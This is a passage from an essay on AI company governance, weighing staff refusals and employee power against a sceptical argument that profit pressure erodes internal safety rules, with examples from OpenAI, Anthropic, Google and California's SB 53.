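Many people who dislike the idea of engineers overruling an election would still approve of that pledge. They can hold both views if they judge a joint refusal by what it protects. Refusing to help a government violate basic rights is easier to defend than refusing because the staff would have voted for somebody else. But staff would decide for themselves which kind of refusal theirs was, and most disputes over military AI are less clear than the case of a register of Muslims.

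Staff can also push a company towards less caution. In 2023, OpenAI's employees defeated a board that had tried to restrain management. People who want staff to have more power for the sake of safety have to accept that staff may use it this way again, especially when a delay would reduce the value of their shares.

These objections apply mostly to a small group that blocks a decision for everyone else. They apply much less to staff who report what they know or refuse to do a task themselves. A coalition that wants to go further could answer some of these objections by holding a secret ballot of all staff before it claims to speak for them.

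### The argument from profit pressure

Some sceptics think the whole effort is aimed at the wrong target. They argue that company structures and internal policies can't withstand the pressure to make money, so the public shouldn't pay them much attention and talented people shouldn't spend careers on them. The argument has four steps:

1. Frontier AI costs so much that developers depend on large investors and suppliers of computing power.
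2. These backers want a return and can take their money elsewhere, so only companies that maximise profit stay at the frontier.
3. Such companies will evade, rewrite or abandon any structure or rule that costs them too much.
4. Attention and talent are limited, and trust in company rules makes legislators less likely to pass laws.

Sceptics regard an AI company's policy team as a lobbying department, so they conclude that people who want to make AI safer through policy should work for governments or independent organisations instead. They generally accept doing technical safety research inside AI companies, because customers also want reliable products.

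The first step is hard to dispute, but the second is too strong. In 2026 Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms and lost it as a customer, but investors still backed its share listing that November. The company then delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. Both decisions may eventually pay off by attracting recruits and reassuring customers. But if every costly refusal counts as profit-seeking, the theory no longer predicts which rules a company will drop.

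Even a company that cares only about profit should give way when losing its researchers would cost more than the concession. This suggests that staff can win concessions despite profit pressure, but mostly ones that cost the company little. The record broadly fits this pattern. OpenAI quickly dropped exit terms it had never enforced, while Google signed its classified contract despite hundreds of objections.

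A good deal of evidence supports the third step. Google removed its ban on weapons, Anthropic gave up its commitment to pause, and OpenAI never gave its safety team the computing power it had promised. There are counterexamples, such as the safety framework that delayed OpenAI's Astra model. OpenAI's nonprofit also kept control of the company in 2025, largely because two attorneys general could have gone to court. Internal rules seem to last longer when someone outside the company can enforce them, which is a reason to seek outside enforcement rather than ignore the rules.

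The fourth step, which would justify moving attention and talent elsewhere, has the least support. Hinks (2023), in *Avoiding AI catastrophe is ‘beyond corporate governance’*, reports the view that AI's risks will inevitably require public governance. Someone can accept that and still think company rules are worth improving in the meantime. BasisPoint Insight's *AI's Corporate Shell Game Must End* even argues that weak federal oversight makes corporate governance more urgent. According to a summary by the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, Seth Baum and Jonas Schuett argue that people concerned with AI's long-term effects have rather neglected corporate governance and could take practical steps to improve it. Nobody has measured whether attention to company rules reduces support for laws.

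Company rules can also become models for law. Frontier companies began publishing safety frameworks voluntarily in 2023, and California's SB 53 now requires large developers to do so. A company can't easily tell legislators that a rule is unworkable when it or a competitor already follows it. The risk is that legislators start from a text the companies wrote to suit themselves. SB 53 also leaves much of a framework's content to the developer, so staff who get precise wording into one help decide how much the law can enforce.

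Staff can also influence a company's lobbying, where sceptics expect profit to do the most harm. OpenAI employees, for instance, objected to the Illinois liability bill before the company withdrew its support. Their objections may not have caused the withdrawal, but outsiders had no comparable chance to raise the matter with the lobbying team.
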